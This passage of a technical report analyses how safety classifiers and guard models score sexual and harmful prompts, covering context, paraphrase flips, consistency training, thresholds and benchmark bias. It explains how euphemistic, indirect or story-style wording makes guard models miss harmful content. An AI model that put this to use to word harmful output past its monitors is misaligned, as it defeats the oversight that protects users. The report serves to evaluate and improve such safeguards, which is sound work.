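| RoBERTa, shorter training | 91% | 30% | 31 | 72 |
| Longformer | 82% | 49% | 28 | 29 |

The search within sexual sentences missed 29 of the 34 harmful stories, even though it used the same list of warning signs as the full system. According to Okulska and Wiśnios, searching the whole story for those words doesn't work well either, because a mother or a teacher can appear in a story without taking part in the sexual scenes. The classifier has to identify which characters take part in those scenes.

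It is less clear that this requires a separate coreference model. Okulska and Wiśnios report higher accuracy for the longer-trained RoBERTa (88%) than for their own system (84%), but the counts in the table imply about 86% for RoBERTa and 89% for their system, so the published figures are inconsistent. Either way, the two methods differ by only a few stories. A model that processes the whole story can apparently learn many of these links from examples.

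"Husband" and "wife" were common in the harmless training stories and absent from the harmful ones, so the researchers proposed a rule that makes a "harmful" verdict less likely when such words appear. The rule suits this dataset, which defines harm mainly by age and family relationships, but in a broader test it could make a classifier miss a story in which a husband coerces his wife.

These are finished stories rather than prompts. A prompt asking for such a story is usually much shorter, so the warning sign is closer to the sexual words. But the sign may still be only a single number or noun. The logged request for a sexual story involving a minor scored 0 even though the user stated the child's age.

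### Messages that depend on earlier ones

A user who sends only the word "more" could want more recipes or more of an explicit story. If, hypothetically, 2% of such messages ask for sexual content, a perfectly calibrated classifier that scores each message in isolation would give all of them 0.02. With the previous message included, the correct score would be close to 0 for the recipes and close to 1 for the story. A low score for a follow-up may therefore mean that the developer gave the model too little text, not that the model made a mistake.

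Role-play can have the same effect. In one conversation that Schneider and colleagues use to illustrate their method, a user told the chatbot to play an arrogant character who enjoys bullying. That instruction scored 0.1, but the chatbot's reply scored 0.6. Scoring only the user's messages would have missed the most toxic part of the conversation.

#### Chats between Roblox players

The largest study of harm that develops over several messages is *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026). Kaushik and colleagues recorded the public chat in four popular games on Roblox, a gaming platform with many underage users, and extracted about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox moderates messages before they appear, so the recordings contain only what other players could read.

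The researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, to search for unsafe blocks and read samples of the ones it flagged. Roblox's filter often masked single explicit words but missed harm that emerged over a conversation. In grooming, for example, an adult may ask a child's age, request a username on another app and suggest a meeting, and each of these messages can seem harmless by itself.

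The language model received messages in blocks of 50, but it still made many mistakes. On 2,000 hand-labelled blocks, it flagged 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. The researchers then reviewed samples of its high-confidence flags. For sexual content, 39 of the 80 flags they reviewed were correct, the lowest share of any category. For grooming, 54 of 80 were correct.

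The study doesn't estimate what share of unsafe messages Roblox's own filter missed, because the researchers could not see most of what it had blocked. The messages are also between players, who write differently from chatbot users.

Including earlier messages can cause false positives. If a user gets an explicit story and then asks for a pasta recipe, a classifier that scores the whole conversation may flag the recipe request. The classifier needs to use the earlier messages to interpret the latest one without adding their scores to the latest message's score.

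#### Text after the first 501 characters

Perspective can also miss context within a single message because its 501-character limit allows only about 90 English words. A typical educational transcript from the TikTok study is nearly twice that long.

Perspective's length limit can spoil a test of framing. If a researcher puts a 600-character description of a novel before a sexual request, Perspective scores only the description. The score might be much lower than for the request alone, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model rates the request as less toxic in a fictional setting. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking the length of every prompt.

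### Whether larger models judge intent better

A large language model can read a whole conversation and a written policy, so it should be better than a small classifier at working out what a user wants. GPT-4's results on hate speech support this. So does *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which compares several kinds of moderation systems and finds that language models with detailed prompts and step-by-step reasoning are more robust, though much slower. Some of the other systems rejected harmless text because it superficially resembled harmful text.

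Larger models don't always judge better. When asked directly whether a statement used or mentioned hate speech, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for hateful use, compared with 7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it missed 4% of the real hateful statements, compared with 20%. Balloli and colleagues compared four Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and found little improvement with size in judging whether health claims were accurate or harmful, though that task tests medical knowledge more than the ability to judge intent. The best current models are well ahead of all of these and probably make fewer such errors.

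A single prompt often doesn't contain enough information to reveal intent. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about how alcohol affects a person's ability to consent to sex. Most are students, trainers or worried friends, but 10 want to take advantage of someone. The best possible score for harmful intent is 0.01 for all 1,000 messages. A larger model may estimate that figure more accurately, but it can't pick out the 10 people, because everyone wrote the same words.

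More context can help. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests requests whose safety depends on their setting. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, it pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. A classifier that receives only the query has to give both versions the same label, so it gets exactly one right whenever the human majority labels them differently. A model that also receives the context could get both right.

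The contexts in such a test are true by design, but a chatbot user can falsely claim to be a nurse or a novelist. A model that treats every stated context as true will sometimes help people who lied, but disregarding all such claims would mean refusing requests from real nurses and novelists.

Benchmark labels can hide this uncertainty. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of chat models on 315 supposedly adversarial prompts in ten languages. GPT-5.2, which they used to rate how adversarial each prompt was, rated 45 of them (14%) as benign or mostly harmless. One of these asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a model that refuses to answer it is scored as safe.

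These ratings did not correlate significantly with how much harder a prompt was for the models to handle safely in one language than in another. The study measured refusals by chat models, not classifier scores, and it doesn't link ambiguous wording to classifier errors.

Intent also matters less for some requests than for others. A sexual story involving a minor is harmful whatever the user's reason for requesting it, so a classifier only has to recognize what the user is asking for. Improving how well the classifier understands text should help a great deal with such requests. It would help much less with the romantic message to a colleague, because the fact that makes the message harassment may not appear in the conversation.

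## Tests that measure how rewording changes the score

Researchers can test whether a classifier's score depends on wording by rewording a text without changing its meaning and scoring both versions. The sexual prompts in the chatbot logs can't be used for this test because they differ in several ways at once. Researchers have run rewording tests on online comments, chatbot responses and harmful requests in general, but hardly ever on sexual prompts. The results also depend on whether the reworded text means the same thing as the original.

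### Measures of inconsistency

Suppose a classifier scores an original text and four paraphrases of it. The simplest measure of inconsistency is the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest. The standard deviation uses all the scores. For m scores p₁ to pₘ with mean p̄, it is

SD = √( Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / m )

A label flip occurs when a paraphrase falls on the other side of the threshold from the original. The label flip rate is the share of originals with at least one such paraphrase:

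LFR = originals with at least one flip / all originals

These measures can disagree, as two sets of invented scores show:

| Set | Original | Paraphrases | Range | SD | Flip at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.42, 0.55, 0.38, 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.06 | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.97, 0.80, 0.93, 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.08 | No |

Set B varies more, but only set A has a flip. At a threshold of 0.85, it would be the other way round.

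The flip rate also rises with the number of paraphrases, because each one is another chance to cross the threshold. If each paraphrase independently has probability q of flipping the label, a set of n paraphrases contains at least one flip with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.05, this probability is 23% for five paraphrases and 54% for fifteen. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used about the same number of paraphrases per text.

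### Swapping names in online comments

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, including Facebook and Reddit. They replaced only one pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, then scored every version with a toxicity model.

They defined four measures. Here f(x) is the score of the original comment x, and f(xₙ) is its score with the name n:

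- **ScoreSens**, for one name, is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments.
- **ScoreDev** is the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names, averaged over comments.
- **ScoreRange** is the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, averaged over comments.
- **LabelDist** is the average over names of 1 − |A ∩ Bₙ| / |A ∪ Bₙ|, where A is the set of comments that the model labels toxic in their original form and Bₙ is the set it labels toxic with the name n.

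ScoreSens averages the signed changes in score, so a name that raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2 has a ScoreSens of zero. It measures whether a name raises toxicity scores on average, while ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure how much scores vary with the choice of name.

For the toxicity model, ScoreRange was between 0.10 and 0.12 and ScoreDev was about 0.02. Some names raised scores by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02. Scores for individual sentences could vary more. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69, so at a threshold of 0.7 only the first counts as toxic.

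LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. It leaves out comments that are non-toxic in both versions, so these values don't mean that 10–40% of all comments changed label. For example, if a model labels 10 of 1,000 comments toxic before a swap and 10 after it, with 8 in common, LabelDist is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33, although only four comments changed label.

The test assumes that the name shouldn't affect the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes fails, since comparing a man to Hitler means something very different from comparing him to Gandhi. The assumption would fail more often for sexual prompts. If a swap turns an adult character into a minor, the score for sexual content involving minors should rise sharply, so a small ScoreRange on that test would indicate a bad classifier.

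### Guard models and paraphrased responses

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on whole-sentence paraphrases. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for hate speech detection. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote a response to each prompt and then paraphrased the response. It also judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those it rejected.

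Their scores run in the opposite direction from most others. A score near 1 means the guard model rates the response as safe, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but it gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41 and so labelled it unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three groups by safety score and calculated a flip rate for each:

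| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

High rates in the middle group are unsurprising, because a small change can raise a score from 0.45 to above 0.5. The first column is more worrying because, for half of the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently called unsafe, it labeled at least one paraphrase "safe". Flips in the other direction were rare.

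#### How many responses flipped

The high rates probably come from few responses. The paper doesn't report the size of each group, but some sizes can be inferred from the percentages. Among responses that Llama Guard 3 8B scored below 0.5, the flip rate was 59.09%, which matches 13 out of 22, so the group probably holds 22 responses or a multiple of 22. If it holds 22, the confidently unsafe group has at most 18, because the two flip rates couldn't both be right if it had more. A result of 9 out of 18 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 71%.

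The confidently safe group is much larger. A flip rate of 0.25% requires at least about 390 responses. If we again assume 22 responses below 0.5, fewer than 4% of all responses had a flip. Pinneri and Louizos report an average flip rate of 44.5% for this model, but that average gives the three groups equal weight.

The problem matters even though the overall rate is low, because a guard model exists to catch the few unsafe responses. But the 50% figure is an imprecise estimate for a small group, and it gives little information about how often a typical response changes label.

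#### Whether the paraphrases kept their meaning

The flips count as errors only if the paraphrases mean the same as the originals. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using 0.80 out of 1 as the threshold for equivalence. The filter accepted 301 pairs, but 108 of them fell below that threshold, so its precision was 64%. The paper's main text mentions a precision of over 90%, but at this threshold the filter reaches that only when it is limited to its most confident judgements, and it then finds fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases.

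The 64% probably makes the filter look worse than it was in the experiment. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most of the sentences that a paraphrasing model writes should be. The filter accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and 10% of the others. If 80% of the candidates in the experiment were good paraphrases, its precision would be

(0.8 × 0.57) / (0.8 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96

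This assumes that bad paraphrases are as easy to spot as the non-equivalent pairs in the test. Bad paraphrases are probably harder to spot, because they tend to be close to the original.

Even a few paraphrases that change a prompt's meaning can distort the flip rate, since one is enough to flip a set. If 4% of accepted paraphrases change the meaning, about a third of sets with ten paraphrases contain at least one of them.

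Some of the published paraphrases changed the meaning of the original. In one, a statement that certain people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became a statement that they "should go back to their own country", and the safety score from Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The lower score seems right because the paraphrase is a familiar xenophobic phrase.

The study also includes sets of refusals and agreements that people wrote and checked by hand, which provide better evidence, though for a narrower kind of text. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of 19 alternative refusals an average safety score above 0.95. Yet for 12 of them, replacing the standard refusal with the alternative changed the score by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. The guard model is therefore unstable on some texts even when the paraphrases are sound.

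These texts are chatbot responses, mostly to prompts about minority groups, and none are sexual prompts. A guard model may use different cues to classify prompts than to classify responses.

### Consistency training

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. The method needs no human labels and works in four steps:

1. The guard model scores every paraphrase in a set.
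2. An algorithm converts the scores to raw values and checks whether they are skewed.
3. It picks a target score for the whole set.
4. Training penalizes the average absolute difference between the paraphrases' scores and the target.

The choice of training target matters most. Training toward the mean, the obvious choice, pushed safety scores upward. The models became more consistent partly by labeling almost everything safe, and their accuracy fell.

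The researchers' alternative uses a measure of skew based on quartiles:

skew = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

If a few paraphrases have unusually high safety scores, the skew is positive and the target is the 25th percentile. If a few have unusually low scores, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile.

For example, a set with safety scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 has raw values of 0, 0.20, 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94, which give a skew of about 0.65. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, 0.55, compared with a mean of 0.68. Training lowers the two high scores a lot and barely changes the rest.

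The table compares each model before and after this training. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Flip rate for responses scored 0.5 or higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
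| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The average flip rate fell by about 59% across the six models, and accuracy rose for five of them. (The paper's figures for the larger Granite Guardian don't quite agree, since its three group rates after training average 5.3%, not 9.1%.)

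The middle column shows that flips became more common for five of the six models among responses that a model scored as safe. This is probably because the training target tends to be low, which moves some safe responses closer to the threshold. Most responses start in the safe group, so the total number of flips may have risen for some models even though the average rate fell.

The training helped only partly with unfamiliar styles. When the researchers paraphrased responses as legalese or pirate talk, flips among responses confidently rated unsafe fell for all six models. But flips among responses confidently rated safe rose for three models, including Llama Guard 3 8B, where they rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

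Consistency doesn't guarantee a correct label. A guard model that gives every version of a harmful request the same high safety score has a flip rate of zero. If a model is trained to score paraphrases the same and some of them differ in meaning, it learns to ignore differences that should affect the score.

#### Temperature scaling

Pinneri and Louizos compared their training with temperature scaling, a simpler method that adjusts scores after the model has produced them. It divides each raw value by a constant T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a score:

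p_T = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

As in ShieldGemma's formula, a higher T pulls scores toward 0.5. Developers choose T to improve calibration.

Temperature scaling can't reduce flips at a threshold of 0.5, although the flip rate in ShieldGemma 9B's ambiguous group appeared to fall from 50% to 3%. A score is above 0.5 exactly when the logit z is positive, and temperature scaling divides z by a positive number, which never changes its sign. Every response and every paraphrase therefore keeps its label.

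The rate fell because responses moved between groups. ShieldGemma's temperature was 5, which raised a safety score of 0.20 to 0.43 and moved the response from "confidently unsafe" to "ambiguous". At that temperature, any response that originally scored between 0.004 and 0.996 falls in the ambiguous group. Thousands of stable responses could join a few unstable ones there and lower the rate.

Pinneri and Louizos report in an appendix that temperature scaling left every flip rate exactly the same when they split the responses at 0.5 instead of into three groups. They still recommend it in the main text to improve consistency for developers who can't retrain a model. Temperature scaling can make scores easier to interpret, but at a threshold of 0.5, a user whose paraphrase changed the verdict would get the same result as before.

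### When a score should change

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) checked more carefully that the label stayed the same in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as storytelling. A person who hadn't seen the original labels then labelled the new versions, and agreed with the originals in 99–100% of cases.

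The storytelling style made three of the four classifiers miss more harmful responses. The share they missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 8B missed slightly fewer, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made little difference to any of them.

The test used only 50 harmful responses, so the largest of these increases amounts to 12 of them. But it is hard to attribute that increase to a change in meaning. A similar test on sexual text would be especially useful because many sexual prompts ask for stories.

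Rewording the classifier's instructions can have a similarly large effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a test in which a language model judged whether a chatbot's responses were harmful. Rewording the model's instructions without changing their meaning changed the share of one chatbot's responses judged harmful by up to 20 percentage points.

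#### Paraphrases that soften the text

Other paraphrases change what the score should be. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences from the web that contained slurs or other sensitive expressions. They gave it no instructions about tone. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale, without being told which were which.

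| Original rating | Share of paraphrases with the same rating | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

More than half of the taboo sentences became merely informal. Inconsistent ratings could explain some of these changes, but inconsistency alone would move about as many sentences up the scale as down, and a statistical test strongly rejected that pattern.

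These paraphrases should often score differently from the originals. For example, a paraphrase that removes a slur should get a lower toxicity score. A rewording test that counts every such drop as an error will exaggerate the classifier's inconsistency.

The ratings measure how offensive the language is, though, not what the author wants. One published example is a question about HIV risk that contains a slur and slang for oral sex. GPT-4o-mini replaced the slur in all three of its paraphrases and the slang in two, without changing the question's meaning. The rewording should lower the toxicity score but leave a score for harmful intent unchanged.

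This problem is likely worse for sexual prompts than for most texts, because chatbots tend to soften sexual language too. A researcher who uses a chatbot to paraphrase explicit prompts may be comparing explicit text with polite text. Asking people to rate the offensiveness and the intent of both versions separately would show how much of a score change is justified.

### A two-by-two test for sexual prompts

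Paraphrasing tests vary the wording and try to keep the meaning fixed. A test has to vary both wording and intent to show which one a classifier responds to more. The simplest design combines each type of wording (explicit or plain) with each type of intent (benign or harmful), which gives four matched prompts on the same topic.

For example, the benign prompts could ask how to tell a partner what one enjoys in bed, and the harmful ones could ask for a message that pressures an unwilling partner into sex. Each would have one version with explicit slang and one without. Everyone involved is an adult. Suppose a classifier gave them these invented scores:

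| | Benign intent | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Plain wording | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The wording effect is the average difference between explicit and plain prompts with the same intent:

((0.62 − 0.05) + (0.70 − 0.15)) / 2 = 0.56

The intent effect is the average difference between harmful and benign prompts with the same wording:

((0.70 − 0.62) + (0.15 − 0.05)) / 2 = 0.09

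Wording affects this classifier's score about six times as much as intent does. Within each row, the classifier scores the harmful prompt above the benign one, but it scores the explicit benign prompt much higher than the plain harmful one. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags both explicit prompts and neither plain one, so it catches half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags half of the benign ones, which is no better than chance.

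The logistic curve affects the comparison between wording and intent. In raw values, the wording effect (3.0) is about four times the intent effect (0.8). Intent also matters more in the plain prompts (1.2) than in the explicit ones (0.4), a difference not visible in the scores. Studies should therefore report both raw values and scores where the scores allow it.

As with framing, a large effect from rewording is expected in a score for sexual content, but it is a flaw in a harassment score or a guard model's safety verdict.

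One set of four prompts isn't enough to separate these effects from the quirks of particular words, so a test would need many sets. If the intent effect varied between sets with a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating its average to within 0.04 with 95% confidence would take about (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.04)², or 96 sets. People should write or at least check the prompts, because of the softening Ferrara and colleagues found. The people who judge intent shouldn't know the scores.

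### The closest published studies

Nobody appears to have published a two-by-two test of this kind on sexual prompts. Three studies from 2026 each cover part of it.

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, come closest to this report's subject matter. They tested six chatbots on requests to justify digital abuse of women, including sexual harassment and image-based sexual abuse. Each chatbot received 1,600 prompts that systematically varied the relationship, the type of abuse, the history of consent and the victim's resistance. Four chatbots refused fewer than 1% of the requests. The researchers also tested the two that refused most requests on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the victim was a partner or someone the user hardly knew. When the victim was a partner, one chatbot failed to refuse 4.4 times as often and the other 10.8 times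 as often.

Lyu and colleagues weighted their sample toward scenarios where refusals had already failed, so those ratios don't describe requests in general. The study also measured refusals instead of classifier scores. All the requests were harmful, and the effect of intent can't be calculated without benign prompts for comparison.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separated wording from intent in existing texts. They labelled each text in four moderation datasets, all of which include some sexual content, separately for offensive surface language, harmful intent and practical instructions for causing harm. They asked four language models to apply one criterion at a time. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts with offensive language, though it also flagged many without it.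 It caught only 33% of those with harmful intent. On ToxicChat's real chatbot prompts, it caught 73% of those with harmful intent, so how well it detects intent depends on the kind of text.

The labels came from another language model's ratings, which agreed with the majority of five human annotators on intent 84% of the time. The texts also aren't matched, so those with harmful intent may differ from the rest in topic or length, and these differences could account for some of the errors.

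*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) has the closest design. It test 647 harmful requests, each worded at three levels of explicitness, and both language models and people checked that the intent stayed the same. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the least explicit versions and 94% of the most explicit, while Qwen3Guard flagged 40% and 99%.

Karne also reworded harmless requests, so the published figures for Qwen3Guard can fill a rough two-by-two table. It shows the share of requests flagged.

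| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct wording | 1.4% | 89% |
| Indirect wording | 0.6% | 40% |

The wording effect is about 25 percentage points and the intent effect is about 64, so intent matters more here, unlike in the invented example. But the table makes the guard model look better than it is. The harmless requests are ordinary chatbot prompts on other topics, so part of the intent effect comes from the change in topic. The threshold was also chosen to flag only 1% of such prompts. A fair test would use harmless requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones, in equally strong language.

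The evidence for sexual prompts is even more limited. Only 46 of the study's 647 requests involve sexual content, the study doesn't break down their flag rates by explicitness, and it excludes the most sensitive categories.

Karne's training experiment shows why a test needs all four kinds of prompt. Before training, Qwen3Guard caught 24% of a held-out set of indirectly worded harmful requests. Training on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness raised that to 98%, but the model then flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed that the model had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. When the training data also included harmless requests at all three levels, false alarms on indirect wording fell to 1.1%, and the model still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

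## What inconsistent scores do to thresholds in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations often reduce a classifier's scores to one figure, the share of a model's responses that reach a threshold. If the classifier scores a harmless text above a harmful one, no threshold can flag the harmful text without also flagging the harmless one. Two equally harmful models can also get very different results because they word their responses differently.

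### Four thresholds and three logged prompts

Published studies use a wide range of thresholds. The WildChat researchers used 0.1 for Detoxify, and Schneider and colleagues used 0.25 to choose which conversations to read. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) counts a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher on Perspective's scale. Other researchers use 0.7, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as an ad hoc choice that papers often leave unreported.

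The table applies all four to the three sexual prompts from the chatbot logs.

| Threshold | Film question (0.36) | Explicit follow-up (0.01) | Story request involving a minor (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| 0.25 | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| 0.5 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 0.7 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The two lower thresholds flag only the mildest prompt, and the two higher ones flag nothing. This is an illustration, because the scores come from OpenAI's endpoint and researchers chose most of these thresholds for other classifiers. But a different threshold wouldn't help much. The story request's score rounds to 0, so only a threshold below 0.005 could catch it. Schneider and colleagues report that most scores in these logs are close to 0, so a threshold that low could flag a large share of ordinary messages.

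### Why a threshold can't repair a ranking error

If a classifier scores the less harmful of two texts higher, no threshold can flag only the more harmful one. Let a be the less harmful text and b the more harmful one, with scores s(a) > s(b). A threshold t flags b only if s(b) ≥ t, but then s(a) > t, so it flags a too. Depending on t, the classifier flags both texts, neither, or only a.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change this. If g is any function that preserves order, then g(s(a)) > g(s(b)), and the same argument applies to the new scores. Temperature scaling and Perspective's normalization both preserve order. A rescaling curve with flat stretches can give a and b the same score, but it can't score b higher than a.

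A classifier's calibration can therefore improve while its ranking does not. Recalibration made Perspective's scores for tweets to British politicians much more accurate as probabilities, but recalibrating along a single rising curve leaves every wrongly ordered pair in the same order.

Correcting the order in which the score ranks texts requires information that the score doesn't contain. A rule could flag a text if either its sexual-content score or its score for sexual content involving minors is high enough, which might catch the story request despite its score of 0. A second classifier could also help, as could rescoring the follow-up together with the earlier messages. These methods work only if the added information distinguishes the texts correctly.

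### How ranking errors affect a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark reports the share of a model's responses that a classifier flags. Let π be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the true positive rate (another name for recall) and FPR the false positive rate (the share of harmless responses that the classifier flags). Then

observed rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Two hypothetical models both write harmful sexual content in 10% of their responses. Model A uses blunt words and model B uses euphemisms.

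| | Model A (blunt) | Model B (euphemistic) |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| TPR | 90% | 50% |
| FPR | 2% | 2% |
| Flagged and harmful | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Flagged and harmless | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 6.8% |

Model B appears to be more than a third safer. It would have to write harmful content in 18% of its responses for the benchmark to rate it as badly as model A. The difference in true positive rate is realistic for some guard models, since Karne found a larger one between direct and indirect wording for Qwen3Guard, though few of those requests were sexual.

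#### The correction and its assumption

Solving the equation for π gives a corrected rate:

π = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires the TPR to exceed the FPR, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as doing better than random guessing. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the estimator for evaluations in which one language model grades another. They estimate the error rates from a sample labelled by people, which need not contain the same share of harmful texts as the benchmark.

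An evaluator can reuse error rates measured on one model for another only if the classifier has the same error rates on both. In the example, correcting each model's result with its own error rates gives the right answer of 10% for both. If the evaluator uses model A's error rates for model B, the estimate for model B is (0.068 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 5.5%. The false gap between the models grows from 4.0 percentage points to 4.5, because dividing by 0.88 enlarges every difference, including those that come from wording.

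*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. Language models graded two other models' answers to academic questions. On biology questions, one grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. The graders were judging correctness, not harm, but the same thing could happen to a safety benchmark if its classifier is much more accurate on one model's style.

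A low true positive rate also makes the corrected rate less certain. Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 responses from each model and has 200 harmful and 200 harmless labelled examples for each. Lee and colleagues' variance formula, without its small-sample adjustments, gives a 95% interval of about ±3.0 percentage points for model A and ±5.1 for model B.

#### A false trend from the word "you"

Wording can create a false trend even in a large dataset. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models' labels with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively.

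Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, which made toxicity seem to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels. Under the crowd's labels, it fell by 0.12 points. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points. When Yue and Vance rewrote second-person words in the third person in a 5% sample, this removed about two thirds of Haiku's error in the trend.

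Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, so this bias may not matter for chatbot evaluations. Also, none of the comments in the study were sexual prompts. But the study shows that replacing an older classifier with a language model doesn't eliminate errors that depend on wording.

### RealToxicityPrompts and repeated sampling

RealToxicityPrompts is the best-known benchmark that relies on a toxicity threshold. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, a quarter of them from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model then continues the first half 25 times, and Perspective scores each continuation. The benchmark has two measures:

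- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50% for non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 87% for toxic prompts.

Both measures look for the worst case, which makes them sensitive to classifier errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless continuations. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 25 is

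1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless continuations and its errors are independent, a model that never wrote anything toxic would have a toxicity probability of 40%, meaning that 40% of prompts would have at least one flagged continuation out of 25. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all 25 continuations follow the same prompt. If the classifier reacts to a topic word that appears in every continuation, it might flag all 25 for 2% of prompts and none for the rest, which gives a toxicity probability of only 2%. The true effect probably lies between these two cases.

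The maximum also rises when scores are more inconsistent, even if their average stays the same. For 25 independent values from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is about two standard deviations above the mean. With a mean score of 0.15, the expected maximum would be about 0.25 if the standard deviation were 0.05 and about 0.35 if it were 0.10. Real toxicity scores aren't normally distributed, but more variable scores generally have a higher maximum.

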